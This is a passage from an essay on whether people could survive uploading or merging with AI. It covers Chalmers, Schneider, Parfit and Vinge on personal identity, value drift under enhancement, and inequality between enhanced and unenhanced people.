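The argument assumes that artificial parts can reproduce everything a neuron does that matters to the mind, and that a person who reasons normally can't be badly wrong about his own experience. People with Anton's syndrome are blind but insist that they can see, which shows that people can be badly wrong about their experience. But they have brain damage, while everything in Chalmers's patient works as before.

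The philosopher Susan Schneider is more cautious. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), she warned that if AI can't be conscious, someone who replaced the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness with microchips would end their life as a conscious being. She also used Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to show how copying a mind could go wrong even if the copy was conscious. In the novel, Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind into an android. The android ends up with his memories and legal identity, but he is still in his original body with the tumour, and must spend the rest of his life in a colony on the Moon.

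Many transhumanists think a person is essentially a pattern of memories and ways of thinking, which could continue in a computer. Schneider objected that the android and the man in the scanner have the same pattern, so both would have to be Jake. If a person must also follow a continuous path through space and time, then the man who walked out of the scanner is Jake and the android is somebody else. Schneider thought this requirement would rule out every kind of uploading as a way to survive. That seems right for a scan, but less obvious for gradual replacement inside the skull, where nothing jumps from one place to another.

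Chalmers tried to extend the case for gradual replacement to faster methods. If Dave survives when engineers replace 1 per cent of his brain each month, it is hard to see why he would die if they made the same replacements over a few hours, minutes or seconds. Replacing the whole brain at once is the limit of this series, so perhaps he would survive that too.

The harmless-scan argument, which treats the upload as only a copy, leads to the opposite conclusion, so at least one of the two arguments is mistaken. Chalmers thinks a pessimist should say that the intermediate stages matter. A ship can remain the same ship while its owner replaces every plank over the years, but a duplicate built from new planks is a different ship. An optimist should say that after a harmless scan Dave survives twice, once in his body and once in the computer. Chalmers leans towards optimism, but he would hesitate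 to undergo any procedure that destroyed his brain all at once.

Gradual replacement is no safer if a particular living brain is essential to each person. In an article that New York Beacon excerpted, Schneider pointed out that on this view any enhancement that replaces parts of the brain with AI components is unsafe. She added that knowingly giving up a property essential to yourself would be "tantamount to suicide". Philosophers disagree about what a person can survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person would survive, and 31 per cent thought the person would die.

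Weir argues that transhumanists face a problem whichever view they take. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that being the same person is nothing more than a certain continuity of memories, intentions and character. If Parfit is right, an upload could be you. But suppose engineers load your mind onto two computers. The uploads are two different people, so they can't both be you. Neither has the better claim, so it seems that neither is you. Yet it would be absurd to welcome one upload and dread two, since a second computer makes no difference to what happens on the first. Parfit concluded that being the same person isn't what matters. He thought people could reasonably care whether their memories and plans continued, but much less than they normally care about staying alive.

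The alternative is that being the same person is a deeper fact, such as having the same soul. Survival would then matter as much as most people think, but nobody has good reason to expect a soul to follow the data into a computer. Weir therefore thinks transhumanists can argue that people could survive as uploads or that such survival is important, but can't easily argue both.

A transhumanist could accept Parfit's view and settle for successors who remember being human and care about human things. That would satisfy someone who mainly wants to prevent indifferent machines from inheriting the world, but it would disappoint someone who wanted to merge to stay alive.

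### Growing away from humanity

Vinge worried that a growing mind might lose its fellow-feeling for the one it started as, and that worry applies even if everybody survives. Chalmers thinks a person can survive a complete redesign of their mind if it is changed one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity throughout. But someone can survive a long series of small changes and end up with very different values. In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines a person who adds one chip for working memory, another for the internet and then many more, and asks, "At what point will you even be you?"

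Suppose that each year of enhancement leaves a woman with 99 per cent of the concerns she had the year before. After a century she has 37 per cent of her original concerns, and after five centuries less than 1 per cent. If she thinks and changes 1,000 times faster than ordinary people, those five centuries of change take six months.

By Bostrom's reasoning about instrumental goals, a woman who cares about people and merges with a machine has a motive to make sure that her future self cares about them too. She might refuse any change that weakened this concern while accepting changes to everything else. This would be difficult, because concern for people isn't located in a separate part of the brain, and learning more about the world can change what a person cares about even if nobody alters the brain directly. Merging therefore starts the new minds with human values but doesn't guarantee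 that they will keep them.

### The enhanced and everybody else

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he did not. He wrote that people have "millions of years of evolutionary baggage" that makes them treat competition as deadly. A machine that engineers built from scratch might be more benign than a creature with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Ordinary human ambition could make an enhanced dictator dangerous, even without any mistake in the design of his goals.

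Pearce regards preserving human nature as it is as a bigger threat to the future of conscious life than a rogue AI, and notes that men killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century. His remedy is to redesign people's motives along with their intelligence. But kind people would be the most willing to have their aggression removed, while a ruthless person could buy the extra intelligence and refuse the change in motives. A government could make the treatment compulsory, but it would then have the power to decide what its citizens wanted. Removing parts of human nature also weakens the case for merger, which depends on the new minds keeping human values because they began as people.

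Enhanced people might harm others without any aggression. Eden suggested that the wider the gap in intelligence, the more indifferent superior minds may be to humans, whether those minds are machines or posthumans. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without intending to, and builders readily destroy an anthill in the way of a motorway. But a large difference in ability doesn't always lead to indifference. Adults spend years looking after babies, and many people care devotedly for a parent with dementia. The first enhanced people would have such ties to parents, children and friends who had stayed as they were. This makes Vinge's hope about their knowledge of their roots reasonable for a generation or two, but less reassuring once enhanced people have no personal memory of anyone unenhanced.

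Vinge hoped, at best, for "benign treatment" of people who remained unaltered, perhaps even with "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Even then, the enhanced would make the real decisions. The unaltered might be rich, healthy and content, but they would have lost power over events, which is one form of displacement. They would also be unable to protect themselves if the enhanced stopped being kind.

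People might not remain free to refuse enhancement. If employers could hire someone whose mind worked ten times faster, anyone who declined would struggle to find a job, much as an office worker would today if they refused to use a computer. People who couldn't pay for enhancement would face the same disadvantage without having chosen it.

The usual reply is that technology becomes cheaper. Mobile phones went from a luxury to something most adults own within a few decades, and governments could pay for enhancement as many already pay for cochlear implants. Whether this would be fast enough depends on how enhancement progresses. If it levels off, people who start late eventually catch up. If ability doubles every year, people who start first stay 32 times as able as those who start five years later, for as long as the doubling continues. They could also use their lead to keep others out, and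 their greater ability would probably let them succeed.

Merging could also make people dependent on whoever supplied the machine part. Schneider, in *AI and the Future of the Mind*, warns that without proper laws, companies could sell their customers' thoughts to the highest bidder, and dictators would have "the ultimate mind control device". Even an honest supplier can go out of business. Around 2020 Second Sight, an American maker of artificial retinas, stopped supporting its implants, leaving blind users with devices in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade. A person who had merged completely would risk losing part of their mind. That is a good enough reason for a sensible person to refuse, so anyone who proposes merging to protect humanity needs another plan to protect those who refuse.
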